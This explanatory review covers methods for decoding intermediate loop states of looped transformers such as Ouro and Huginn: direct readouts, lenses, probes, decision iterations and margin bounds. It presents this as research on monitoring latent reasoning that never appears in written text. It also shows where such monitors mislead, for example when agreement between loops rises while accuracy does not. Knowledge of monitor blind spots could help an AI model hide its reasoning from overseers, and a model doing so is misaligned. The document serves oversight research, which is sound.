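# Reading intermediate computation in looped transformers before the final answer

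## Looped language models and what it means to read them early

A looped transformer is a language model that applies the same block of layers several times to each token before it produces the next one. It is also called a recurrent-depth or depth-recurrent transformer. Each pass through the block is one loop, and each loop produces a hidden state for every token, a vector of a few thousand numbers that holds what the model has computed so far. Anyone with the model's weights can record these vectors and try to work out what the model is about to answer, what steps it is taking to get there, and whether the answer will be right.

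Researchers want to read looped models early largely for safety reasons. AI companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering, but computation inside the loops never appears in that text. After reports that OpenAI had built looping into part of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, several safety experts told Kahn (2026) they feared it would set a precedent for models whose reasoning nobody can follow (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*).

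### One pass or several

An ordinary transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Within a layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions into each vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again at the bottom of the stack. The number of layers is fixed, so if a problem needs more sequential steps than there are layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and run the stack again with that text added to the input, as it does in a written chain of thought.

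A looped model gets additional computation steps without generating text, by running the same layers repeatedly. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) denote a block of k layers that runs L times as (k ⊗ L). Such a model stores only the parameters of a k-layer network but does as much computation as a kL-layer network. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and Saunshi and colleagues proved that T loops can simulate T steps of chain of thought.

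Models differ in what enters the second and later loops. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, sort the released models into two groups on this basis. In a carry loop the prompt enters once, as the starting state h(0), and the update rule is

h(t+1) = f(h(t))

where f is the repeated block and t counts the loops. After the start, the prompt survives only in so far as the state still holds it. In a re-read loop, some separate layers (the prelude) first turn the prompt into an embedding e, and the model supplies e again at every loop:

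s(t+1) = f(s(t), e)

Here the starting state s(0) is random noise. In both rules, the state contains one vector for every token position in the sequence, because the attention layers inside f mix information across positions.

The two designs are also trained differently. Carry loops learn to predict the next token within a fixed number of loops. Re-read loops train with a random number of loops, which pushes them to reach the same prediction from any starting noise and at any sufficient depth. So after two of four loops, a carry loop is halfway through a fixed-length procedure, whereas a re-read loop's state is closer to a rough version of the result that further loops would refine.

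### The models behind the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from two models, one of each design. Ouro, from ByteDance, is the simplest form of carry loop. Its entire stack of layers repeats, with no prelude before it and no further layers (a coda) after it. Zhu and colleagues trained it in two sizes on 7.7 trillion tokens, at first with eight loops and later with four (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and Ouro-2.6B has 48. Both run the stack four times, so a token passes through 96 layers in the smaller model and 192 in the larger. Each size also has a "Thinking" version, which the developers tuned on written reasoning. Ouro-RLTT, from a different group, is a variant of the 2.6B model with additional reinforcement learning.

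Ouro has an exit gate, a small trained component that gives a probability of stopping after each loop. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu et al., 2026) summarizes the gate's training, which has two stages. In the first, the gate and the rest of the model learn together, under a penalty that pulls the exit probabilities towards an even spread over the loops. In the second, the gate learns from whether one more loop improved the prediction. The first stage matters for reading the states because an even spread of exits makes every loop's output count during training, so the model learns to predict from all four states through the output layers.

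*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that re-reads the prompt's embedding at every loop. Two prelude layers turn the prompt x into the embedding e = P(x), and the model draws its initial state s(0) from a normal distribution. At each loop, an adapter matrix merges each token's state and embedding, both vectors of 5,280 numbers, into one vector of the same size, which then goes through four repeated layers. After the last loop, two coda layers and the output matrix convert the state into probabilities. Huginn has only eight distinct layers, but at 32 loops its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

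During training, Geiping and colleagues drew a new number of loops for every sequence, from a distribution with a mean of about 32 and a long tail of much higher values. Draws of one or two loops were very rare, so the coda was barely trained on the earliest states. The benchmark results are consistent with this limited training. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion where guessing scores 25%, Huginn reached 29% with one loop, 43% with four, 59% with eight and 65% with 32. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it solved practically none with one loop and more than a third with 32. A garbled readout from Huginn's first loop may therefore reflect how rarely training used so few loops, and it does not prove that the state holds nothing useful.

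Three more models appear in comparisons. Parcae is a re-read loop from Prairie and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Parcae* studies how to keep looped models stable in training and how they scale. Rec-OLMo adds a re-read loop like Huginn's to OLMo-2, an existing open model. LoopUS converts another existing model, Qwen3-1.7B, into a carry loop with its own stopping mechanism. The specifications below follow Olszowiec and colleagues.

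| Model | Loop | Layers before / repeated / after | Width of hidden state | Loops in training | Exit gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 0 / 24 / 0 | 2,048 | 4 | yes |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 0 / 48 / 0 | 2,048 | 4 | yes |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 2 / 25 / 1 | 2,048 | up to 20 | yes |
| Huginn-3.5B | re-read | 2 / 4 / 2 | 5,280 | 32 on average | no |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 4 / 6 / 4 | 2,048 | 16 on average | no |
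| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 / 8 / 8 | 1,536 | 8 on average | no |

All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. Much larger looped models exist, but outside researchers cannot yet record their states. On 23 November 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a model with about 750 billion parameters that runs 28 layers of the earlier GLM-5 twice. According to iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), the company promised to publish the weights after further safety checks, and no independent test results were available. Even with the weights, researchers could examine only one early loop, because the model makes just two passes.

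Less is public about Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics that the company had limited its use of looping and would share details later. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* quotes him as saying that the depth of the computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the article's example of how depth is counted, a four-layer network that runs its two middle layers three times is eight layers deep. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of layers or loops.

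*Closing the Loop* (2026) presents OrbitLM, another looped model, which was trained on 1.48 trillion tokens and is comparable to the smaller Ouro on several mathematics and science benchmarks. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Loopie, a family of looped mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their weights for each token. It is an open question whether findings from Ouro and Huginn carry over to any of these models, or to a model two hundred times their size.

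### Two meanings of "before the answer"

A looped model computes through repeated loops for each token and across the tokens of its response. "Before the answer" can therefore mean in an earlier loop or at an earlier token, and papers do not always distinguish the two. For example, suppose a model with four loops receives this question: "Anna has 3 bags of 4 apples and eats 5 apples. How many remain?" The correct answer is 7, but the model responds, "3 bags of 4 apples make 11 apples. 11 minus 5 is 6. The answer is 6."

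In the first case, the model has written "The answer is" and completed two of the four loops for the next token, so "before the answer" means before the remaining two loops. The correct answer is "7", but the model will output "6". Predicting which answer the model will give is different from predicting whether that answer will be right. If the state after loop 2 already decodes to "6", it matches the output of the last loop, which is called endpoint agreement. The agreement is perfect even though the answer is wrong. If loop 2 instead gives "7" and the later loops change it to "6", the early state is correct but disagrees with the endpoint.

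When the model has written only "3 bags of", all four loops for these tokens are complete, but it has not yet written the sentences with the calculation. "Before the answer" here means before those later tokens. Predicting from this point that the response will end in "6" would be remarkable, because it would require a trace of the mistake before the mistake appears in the text. It would be much less remarkable to predict only that the final answer will be wrong, since that requires just some indication that this model tends to fail on questions like this one.

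The two moments also differ in whether the result is already determined. Given the states after loop 2, the remaining loops can produce only one result. The remaining tokens are usually not determined, because models pick tokens partly at random, so the same three opening words can lead to "6" in one run and "7" in the next. A forecast made early in the text can therefore only give the odds of each answer.

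The model may also write the answer before it reaches the official final answer. In the example, it writes "11 minus 5 is 6" one sentence earlier, so a readout taken after that point may simply pick up a number that is already there. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that 56% of 1,557 usable Ouro-RLTT responses to synthetic logic questions contained the correct conclusion before the line reserved for the final answer. A real forecast has to come from answer-free text, the part of a response in which no answer has yet appeared.

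Question difficulty causes a related problem. If a test compares responses to different questions, a method can score well by recognizing which questions are hard, without any information about how a particular response is going. Kirin therefore separates comparisons across questions from comparisons within a question. A within-question comparison might use two responses to Anna's problem, one ending in "7" and the other in "6". Both responses answer the same question, so difficulty cannot explain why a method rates one above the other.

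### Readouts, lenses and probes

A readout is any procedure that turns a hidden state into a statement about the model's computation. The simplest, the direct readout, decodes the state at the end of a loop with the model's own output layers, as if that loop were the final one. In Ouro, these layers are the final normalization and the output matrix, while in Huginn the state passes through the coda layers first. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that every loop ends at the same place in the network as the final loop, so the output layers receive the kind of input they are meant to take. In an ordinary transformer, a state from the middle of the stack has never gone directly to the output layers.

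Lenses extend the same idea to states inside a loop, between one layer and the next. The logit lens applies only the final normalization and the output matrix, while the coda lens also runs the coda layers. At the end of a loop, the direct readout is the same as the logit lens in Ouro, because Ouro has no coda, and the same as the coda lens in Huginn. In all other cases, a lens gives the output layers vectors they were never trained on, and an unintelligible result can come from this mismatch as easily as from a lack of information in the state.

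Direct readouts and lenses both return tokens from the model's vocabulary, so they can return "6" but not a judgment that 6 is wrong. To get that judgment, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and leaves the model unchanged. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and converts it into a probability that the answer is correct. It learns the weights from past responses with known outcomes. Kirin's standard version joins the states of three layers on all four loops, which gives the probe 24,576 numbers as input. With so many numbers and at most a few thousand responses to learn from, a probe will always find some pattern that fits, so it should be judged only on questions outside the training data.

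The usual measure of that performance is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect answers 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, three are in the right order (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

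AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all of them would leave it unchanged, although the scores would no longer be reliable as probabilities. Calibration measures that reliability. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A model can become more accurate from loop to loop while also becoming more overconfident, so the two measures need to be checked separately.

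A successful readout shows that an outside observer can decode information from the model's state, but no AUROC, however high, can show whether the model uses that information to produce its answer. A state may well contain the number of apples as a by-product that no later layer uses. Kirin states explicitly that the probes on Ouro-RLTT do not test for use.

Researchers have to intervene in the computation to test whether the model uses an intermediate value. The standard method is activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another. Suppose that in a second run Anna has 5 bags containing 20 apples in total and eats 5, leaving 15. If researchers copy the part of the state that seems to hold the 20 into the original run, and the answer changes to 15, then the later computation depends on that part.

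Copying a state from one prompt to another is harder to interpret in a looped model. In a carry loop, only the state passes to the next loop, so copying it at every token position also copies everything the model has kept from the other prompt. The answer must then change, which shows nothing about the 20 in particular. The experiment is informative only if it copies less of the state. In a re-read loop, the model reads the original prompt again at the next loop, which can undo the copy. Olszowiec and colleagues found that even random noise fifty times the size of the entry state had little effect on re-read models. An unchanged answer in such a model is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the copied information.

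## Reading each loop through the model's own output layers

The direct readout needs no training, so researchers can apply it to any looped model with public weights. Olszowiec and colleagues applied it to eight: the base and Thinking versions of Ouro in both sizes, LoopUS, Parcae, Huginn and Rec-OLMo. They gave each model up to 300 prompts from each of five sets: MATH competition problems, GSM8K word problems, plain arithmetic such as "What is 17 + 25?", HotpotQA questions with a short accompanying passage, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

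The models first wrote their answers, always picking the most probable token. The researchers then ran the prompt and answer through the model together and decoded the state after every loop at every position. Readouts within the prompt can be compared with the actual next token in the text, which measures correctness, though only in the narrow sense of predicting how a question is worded. Within the answer, the only reference is the token the model went on to write, so those readouts measure endpoint agreement, meaning whether a loop's prediction matches that of the last loop.

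Both models' loop counts matter for the results. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, although its developers trained it with four, to see what happens beyond the training depth. They ran Huginn for 16 loops, half its training average, to save computation.

### How early the top token becomes final

The central measure for the answer tokens is the decision iteration, the first loop from which the most probable token stays the same until the end. If a(t) is the top token after loop t and T is the last loop, the decision iteration is the smallest t for which

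a(t) = a(t+1) = … = a(T)

Suppose a model with six loops has generated "11 minus 5 is" and the readouts for the next token are "5", "6", "7", "6", "6", "6". The final token "6" first appears after loop 2, but loop 3 replaces it with "7". It returns in loop 4 and stays, so the decision iteration is 4, and the top token has flipped three times. If all six loops had given "6", the decision iteration would be 1, with no flips. The decision iteration can be identified only after the last loop, because an observer who sees "6" after loop 2 cannot tell whether it will last.

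In six of the eight models, most answer tokens had a decision iteration of 1. The share ranged from 76% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking to 89% in Ouro-2.6B, averaged over every set except HotpotQA. On most of these sets, the six models had decided 90% of the tokens by loop 2 or 3, and the slowest case took until loop 5. LoopUS decided only 33% at the first loop but 96% by the second. Huginn also started at 33% but reached 90% only between loops 8 and 11 of 16.

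Huginn's re-read design does not fully explain its slow pace, because Parcae and Rec-OLMo are also re-read models, and about 88% of their tokens were decided at loop 1. Part of the difference may lie in how much computation a loop contains. One loop takes a token through 24 or 48 layers in Ouro but only eight in Huginn, counting the prelude and coda. Each further loop in Huginn adds four layers, so it needs five loops to reach 24 layers and 11 to reach 48. Measured in layers, Huginn's tokens are decided not much later than Ouro's. LoopUS does not fit this explanation, since its first readout comes after 28 layers. Its first loop seems to be a special case, with very poor predictions on the prompt as well.

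In most models, prompt tokens took more loops than answer tokens to reach their final top token. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 61–77% of prompt tokens had reached it after one loop, compared with 76–89% of answer tokens. This is probably because a model can more easily predict its own text, which it wrote by always taking the most probable token, than someone else's question. The high figures for answers therefore depend partly on the kind of text, which matters to anyone monitoring a model.

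### What the later loops change

If the top token is usually final after one loop, the remaining loops must be doing something else, or nothing. Olszowiec and colleagues measured how far the whole probability distribution moves from each loop to the next, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(t) = Σ p(t+1, v) · log [ p(t+1, v) / p(t, v) ]

Here p(t, v) is the probability of token v after loop t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. The researchers added up the divergence over all the loops to get the total movement, then calculated what fraction of it came after the decision iteration. That fraction averaged 73–88% in Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 46% in Huginn and 35% in LoopUS.

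These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. A token with a decision iteration of 1 has a fraction of 100% by definition, because all movement between loops comes after the decision, however small that movement is. A model that decides most tokens at the first loop will therefore show a high average almost automatically. The gap between the two most probable tokens also kept growing after the decision, which is more informative because it shows that the later loops were strengthening a choice already made.

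In *Learning from Recurrence*, Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) converted OLMo-2-1B into a re-read model with seven layers in the prelude, four in the repeated block and five in the coda, trained with four loops on average. They had it generate solutions to all 7,473 GSM8K training problems with four loops, and decoded the state after each loop at all 715,596 positions of the generated text. At 95.6% of positions, the top token was the same after all four loops. When the final top token differed from the first loop's, it was among the first loop's five most probable tokens in 99.4% of cases.

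Later loops in this model thus rarely promoted a token that the first loop had ranked low. Where the top token stayed the same, its probability rose while the combined probability of the top ten barely changed, so most of the gain came from the other tokens in the top ten. This shift was largest where the first loop had been uncertain and disappeared where the first loop had been confident. Most reordering also happened early. Among the tokens that the first loop had ranked second to tenth, the second loop accounted for 93% of the changes in order visible by the fourth.

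When Chen and colleagues decoded an early state, the coda's attention layers could still draw on the four-loop states of all earlier tokens. The first-loop readout therefore benefited from computation that a model running only one loop would not have done, which makes the first loop look better than it would on its own.

*UpLoop* (2026), which describes a method for adding gated loops to an existing language model, reports a similar sharpening. Over three loops, the average probability of the top token rose from 0.18 to 0.23 and then to 0.44, while most top tokens stayed the same. These figures do not include accuracy, so they do not show whether the higher confidence is justified.

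Later loops may also gather information. Olszowiec and colleagues inserted a sentence stating the answer into the HotpotQA prompts, then measured how much the last prompt token attended to the answer words, compared with attention spread evenly over the text. The ratio rose from 0.12 at the first loop to almost 2 at the last in Ouro-1.4B, and from 0.43 to 2 in Huginn. Those two models apparently focused on the answer only after the first loop. The ratio stayed near 1 in Parcae and Rec-OLMo and fell to 0.01 in LoopUS. The measurement covers only the last layer of the repeated block, and attention to a word does not prove that the model used it.

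Whether the hidden state has settled is a poor guide to whether the top token is final. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a state as settled if its average step in the last third of the loops was less than a quarter as long as in the first third. By this standard, Huginn's states settled for 98–99% of tokens, yet its top token changed about 1.4 to 1.7 times per token, more than in any other model. In Ouro-1.4B, only 10–19% of the states settled, but about 80% of the answer tokens were final after one loop. A hidden state can keep moving for many loops without changing the top token, though even a small movement can change it when two candidates have nearly equal scores.

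Ouro's exit gate fires well after the top token in the readouts has stopped changing. Olszowiec and colleagues took the gate to have fired at the first loop from which its exit probability stayed above 0.5. On average, the top token was final after 1.4 to 1.8 loops, depending on the version, and the gate fired at loop 4.7 to 5.9, a gap of 3.2 to 4.1 loops. In LoopUS the gap was 16.6 loops out of 20. The Ouro figures need care because an ordinary run ends after four loops, before the average firing point. The gate also wasn't trained to detect a stable top token, and a loop that raises the right token's probability from 60% to 90% improves the prediction without changing the top token. Still, the gap shows that waiting for the gate is an inefficient way to find out when the top token has stopped changing.

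### Whether the last loop is the best one

Agreement with the last loop is a good sign only if the last loop's predictions are accurate. Olszowiec and colleagues tested this on the prompt tokens, where each loop's prediction can be compared with the actual text. They also counted fixes (tokens that the first loop got wrong and the last got right) and breaks (the reverse). The table gives their results as percentages of prompt tokens, averaged over the five sets. "Best" is the most accurate loop, chosen separately for each set.

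| Model | Loops run | First loop correct | Best loop correct | Last loop correct | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 53.4 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 20 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 20.1 | 2.1 |
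| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 36.8 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Huginn-3.5B | 16 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 19.1 | 2.5 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 43.7 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

The models split text into tokens differently, so the rows are more useful for seeing how each model's results change from loop to loop than for judging which model is better.

The larger base Ouro model was most accurate at loop 4 and the smaller at loop 3 or 4, the depth its developers trained. Running two extra loops lowered Ouro-1.4B's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and worsened its calibration. Its expected calibration error had been as low as 0.057 at an earlier loop but ended at 0.087. This suggests that Ouro learned a procedure of fixed length and cannot simply run longer for a better result. It is not evidence against the fourth loop, which is the last one in normal use.

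The Thinking versions are more puzzling, since they mostly peaked well within the training depth. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking did best at loop 1 or 2 on four of the five sets, while the 1.4B version did best at loop 1 on three and at loop 5 on the other two. By loop 6, two loops past the training depth, both had changed more first guesses from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Their calibration error had also risen, from 0.13 to 0.18 in the smaller model and from 0.14 to 0.21 in the larger. The test may also suit these models badly, because they learned to write solutions. Their later loops could well become worse at predicting the wording of a question without becoming worse at solving it.

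As expected from its design, Huginn's accuracy rose from 45% to 62% and then held steady, with 95% of the gain in place by loops 8 to 10. Parcae and Rec-OLMo gained two to four points in the first few loops and then stayed flat. LoopUS made nearly all its progress between the first and second loops. In these models, a readout from the second half of the loops is about as accurate as the last one.

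For 3–11% of prompt tokens, depending on the model, an earlier loop's top token was right and the last loop's was wrong. These correct predictions are hard to recover, and a majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop. Some of them are right by chance, because a model whose top token changes often makes several guesses at each position. To use the earlier loops, a monitor would need a way to tell which of them to trust.

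Fu, You and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of loss, which they called "latent overthinking", in *Think-at-Hard*. They fine-tuned an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, into Ouro's design with two loops rather than using the released Ouro. They then measured its next-token predictions on written solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems. Both loops were right on 71.0% of tokens and both were wrong on 18.2%. The second loop corrected the first on 8.7% of tokens and replaced a right prediction with a wrong one on 2.1%. Running the second loop on every token therefore raised accuracy from 73.1% to 79.7%, and running it only on the tokens that the first loop got wrong would have raised it to 81.8%.

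The last figure comes from an oracle, a rule that looks up the right token before deciding whether to continue. When a model writes its own solution, there is no right token to look up, so Fu and colleagues used the choices of a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Compared with always running two loops, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 40.6% to 47.9%, and by about two points on two other benchmarks. Some of that improvement may come from the larger model, because its choices guide every decision to stop or continue. The breaks do not depend on the oracle, and they show that extra computation sometimes overwrites a correct prediction. Fixes were still four times as common as breaks, so an observer with no other information should prefer this model's second loop to its first.

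### Why an early token is not an early outcome

Chen and colleagues tested several looped models on GSM8K and found that they scored well below their usual accuracy when they ran only one loop, which is evidence against the idea that the first loop mostly determines the final answer. Ouro solved 26% of the problems with one loop and 80% with four. LoopUS solved a single problem with one loop and 49% of them with eight. Even their own converted model, in which 95.6% of the tokens kept the same top choice from the first loop to the last, improved from 41% with one loop to 56% with four.

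*LoopAhead* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast for Ouro-1.4B running its normal four loops. The paper studies drafting text from early loops as a way to speed up looped models. Given the same preceding text, the early loops mostly produced the same next token as the full model, but accuracy fell substantially when the model generated complete answers with early loops only.

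The two results are compatible because, in the readouts, the early loop's input at every position is text that the full model generated. If loop 1 ranks a wrong token first, that counts as one disagreement, and the next position continues from the full model's token. In a real one-loop run, the wrong token stays in the text and all later tokens are conditioned on it.

The responses that Chen and colleagues analysed averaged about 96 tokens, so the 4.4% of positions where the top token changed amount to about four per response. Some of these changes will harmlessly replace one wording with another, but others may decide the result. Fu and colleagues trained a model to run a second loop only where needed, and the tokens that most often received one were "But" and "So", after which an argument can change direction.

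Many of the other tokens carry hardly any information about the outcome. In the wrong response to Anna's apple problem, a model needs very little computation to continue "3 bags" with "of", and the last "6" only repeats a number from the sentence before. The "11" matters most because that is where the multiplication goes wrong, but an average over all answer tokens gives "of" the same weight.

This averaging may also explain why difficulty had so little effect on the results. Harder problems need harder steps, but most of the words around those steps are no harder to predict. From the easiest to the hardest of the five MATH levels, the number of flips changed by less than 0.08 per token in every model, and the share of settled states by less than three percentage points. The exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where flips rose from 1.3 per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit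 numbers.

The direct readout can therefore show the next token quite reliably in most of these models. To test whether a problem's answer is readable early, researchers need questions with single-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and they have to read the answer before the model has written any reasoning that contains it.

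## When an early answer survives to the last loop

Multiple-choice questions let researchers follow a complete answer through the loops, because the options are fixed and a readout can score each one after every loop. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, did this with Huginn and Ouro-1.4B to explain why the highest-scoring option often stays the same while the scores keep changing. Their explanation is a theorem about scores in general, which holds for any looped model.

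### Four tests, from crude to exact

Let s(t, k) be the score of option k after loop t, and let a be the option that leads at that point. T is the last loop. For each competitor b, the theorem uses the leader's gap and the amount by which the competitor gains on the leader by the end:

g(b) = s(t, a) − s(t, b)

δ(k) = s(T, k) − s(t, k)

u(b) = δ(b) − δ(a)

If a competitor b starts g(b) behind the leader and then gains u(b) on it, the leader's final lead over b is g(b) − u(b). The early answer therefore survives if every competitor gains less than its gap. The final margin R is the smallest of these final leads.

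To calculate R, one needs to know how every score changed. Suppose one knows only the size of the largest change, max|δ|. In the worst case, the leader falls by that much and its closest competitor rises by that much, so the smallest gap, m, shrinks by twice the largest change. This gives the crudest of four bounds, which Luo and Yu arrange in a chain:

m − 2·max|δ| ≤ m − (max δ − min δ) ≤ m − max u ≤ R

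If any of the four is positive, the early answer survives. If one of the first three is negative, the early answer can still survive, because R may be positive.

Take a question with four options:

| Option | Early score | Change | Final score | A's early gap | Gain on A | A's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | – | – | – |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
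| D | −2 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 4 | −0.4 | 4.4 |

Answer A leads early and still leads at the end, by 0.9. The crude lower bound on its final lead is 1 − 2 × 2.0 = −3.0, which is negative and so cannot show that A survives. Luo and Yu split the difference of 3.9 between the actual lead and this bound into three parts, which they call slacks.

The common shift accounts for 2.1. All four scores went up, and an increase that every option shares cannot change their order. The second bound therefore uses the range of the changes, 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9, instead of twice the largest change, and comes to −0.9. Luo and Yu prove that no better guarantee is possible from the range alone, since the closest competitor could gain the full 1.9 while the other scores stay the same.

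Direction accounts for another 0.4. The range compares C, which gained the most, with D, which gained the least, but the leader is A. The largest gain relative to A is 1.5, so the third bound is −0.5.

The remaining 1.4 is pairing slack, which arises because the third bound subtracts C's gain from B's gap, as if one competitor had both. C gained a lot but started far behind, while B started close but gained almost nothing. The calculation gives the true margin of 0.9 only when each gain is subtracted from the same competitor's gap. With two options there is only one competitor, so the pairing slack is always zero.

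### How large the slacks are in Huginn and Ouro

Luo and Yu measured the slacks on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. In the main single-token experiment, the prompt listed the options, and each option's score was the log probability of its letter. They applied the tests after a quarter, half and three quarters of the loops (loops 8, 16 and 24 of Huginn's 32, and loops 1, 2 and 3 of Ouro's four). If a test failed at all three points, they counted the last loop. The table converts their results for 128 questions per set into the average loop at which each test first passed.

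| Model and questions | Crude test | Without common shift | With direction | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, ARC | 24.9 | 21.6 | 18.1 | 14.6 |
| Huginn, MMLU | 21.7 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| Ouro, ARC | 2.73 | 2.51 | 1.93 | 1.76 |
| Ouro, MMLU | 3.15 | 2.95 | 2.05 | 1.79 |

The loop numbers must fall from left to right, because each test passes whenever the one before it does, so only the size of each drop is an empirical finding. In Ouro, the largest drop by far comes from direction, while Huginn's three drops are about equal.

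The researchers also scored the full text of each option by its log probability per character, using 32 questions per set with the options in four different orders. In this test, direction and pairing together brought the first pass forward by 22.5–34.4% of the total depth more than removing the common shift did, or about 7 to 10 loops in Huginn and 1.2 to 1.4 in Ouro. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions, and the 95% interval for the highest one runs from 26.6% to 42.6%.

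The exact test can pass earlier than the decision iteration that Olszowiec and colleagues measured, because it passes as soon as the leading option matches the final answer, even if the model then switches to another option for a few loops before returning to it.

Many early answers survive the later loops simply because the gaps between the early scores are large enough. Luo and Yu tested whether later loops also favour the leading answer by keeping the early scores and reassigning the four observed changes to the options in all 24 possible ways. In the example above, A survives 18 of the 24 assignments and loses only when B receives the change of 2.0. If later loops favoured the leader, real runs would preserve the early answer more often than the reassigned changes do. Huginn's runs preserved it less often, in 78.1% of cases against 82.3% on MMLU and in 69.5% against 76.5% on ARC, so its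 later changes tend to work against the leader slightly more than a random assignment would. For Ouro, the differences were too small to separate from chance.

Part of the movement in the scores does not reflect a choice between the options. If the log probabilities of all four letters rise by the same amount, the model has moved probability to the letters from the rest of its vocabulary, and its preferences among them are unchanged. Luo and Yu separated this common movement from changes in preference, measuring both as squared changes in log probability. On MMLU, both parts shrank between Huginn's early and late loops, the preference part from 0.61 to 0.003 and the common part from 2.2 to 0.001. Because the common part shrank faster, the preference part's share of the movement rose from 22% to 74%. The share did not clearly rise on ARC.

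Rounding can also make preferences look more settled than they are. In a smaller set of runs on MMLU, Huginn's option scores all moved by exactly the same amount in 74 of 992 steps between loops. This never happened when Luo and Yu repeated the calculation with higher numerical precision.

None of the four tests can forecast, because they all use the scores after the last loop, when the final answer is already known. Luo and Yu also tried forecasting on Huginn, with stopping rules that could use only a window of four loops. At a target of 2.5% disagreement with the final answer, a rule based on the range of the changes saved 23.0% of the computation, compared with 23.9% for subtracting the average change and 21.7% for using the raw changes. The range removes the common shift better than the average does in completed runs, but it did not produce better forecasts.

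### Agreement without correctness

Luo and Yu also compared the same letter-scored answers with the answer key. Between loop 4 and loop 32, Huginn changed 24 of its 128 MMLU answers from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong, and 30 from one wrong option to another. Nearly half of these changes therefore had no effect on accuracy. The next table, calculated from their counts, shows for each loop how many of the 128 answers matched the last loop and how many were correct.

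| Loop | MMLU: same as last | MMLU: correct | ARC: same as last | ARC: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 29 | 25 | 28 |
| 4 | 67 | 27 | 27 | 31 |
| 8 | 72 | 38 | 51 | 18 |
| 16 | 108 | 46 | 99 | 28 |
| 24 | 120 | 45 | 117 | 27 |
| 31 | 124 | 45 | 123 | 27 |
| 32 | 128 | 44 | 128 | 27 |

By loop 16, 108 of the MMLU answers already matched those from the last loop, but 68 of those were wrong. On ARC, agreement rose from 25 answers to 123, while the number of correct answers hardly changed. A monitor that used agreement between loops as a sign of reliability would have rated Huginn as increasingly reliable even though its answers were not improving.

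The ARC result is an extreme case, because guessing among four options would give about 32 correct answers and Huginn ended with 27. Huginn seems unable to turn the information it holds into an option letter. On 32 questions from each set, Luo and Yu compared letter scoring with scoring the text of the options without listing them in the prompt. Correct answers rose from 8 to 14 on ARC and from 10 to 15 on MMLU, though neither gain was statistically clear.

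Format affected stability even more. Averaged over loops 8, 16 and 24, letter-scored answers differed from the last-loop answer in the same format 34% of the time on ARC and 36% on MMLU, compared with 6% and 7% for text-scored answers. The two formats gave the same final answer on only 10 of the 32 ARC questions and 12 of the 32 MMLU questions, not far above the eight matches expected from random choices. The prompts also differed, so the scoring method may not be the only cause. Still, the answer an observer decodes from an early loop depends partly on the readout format.

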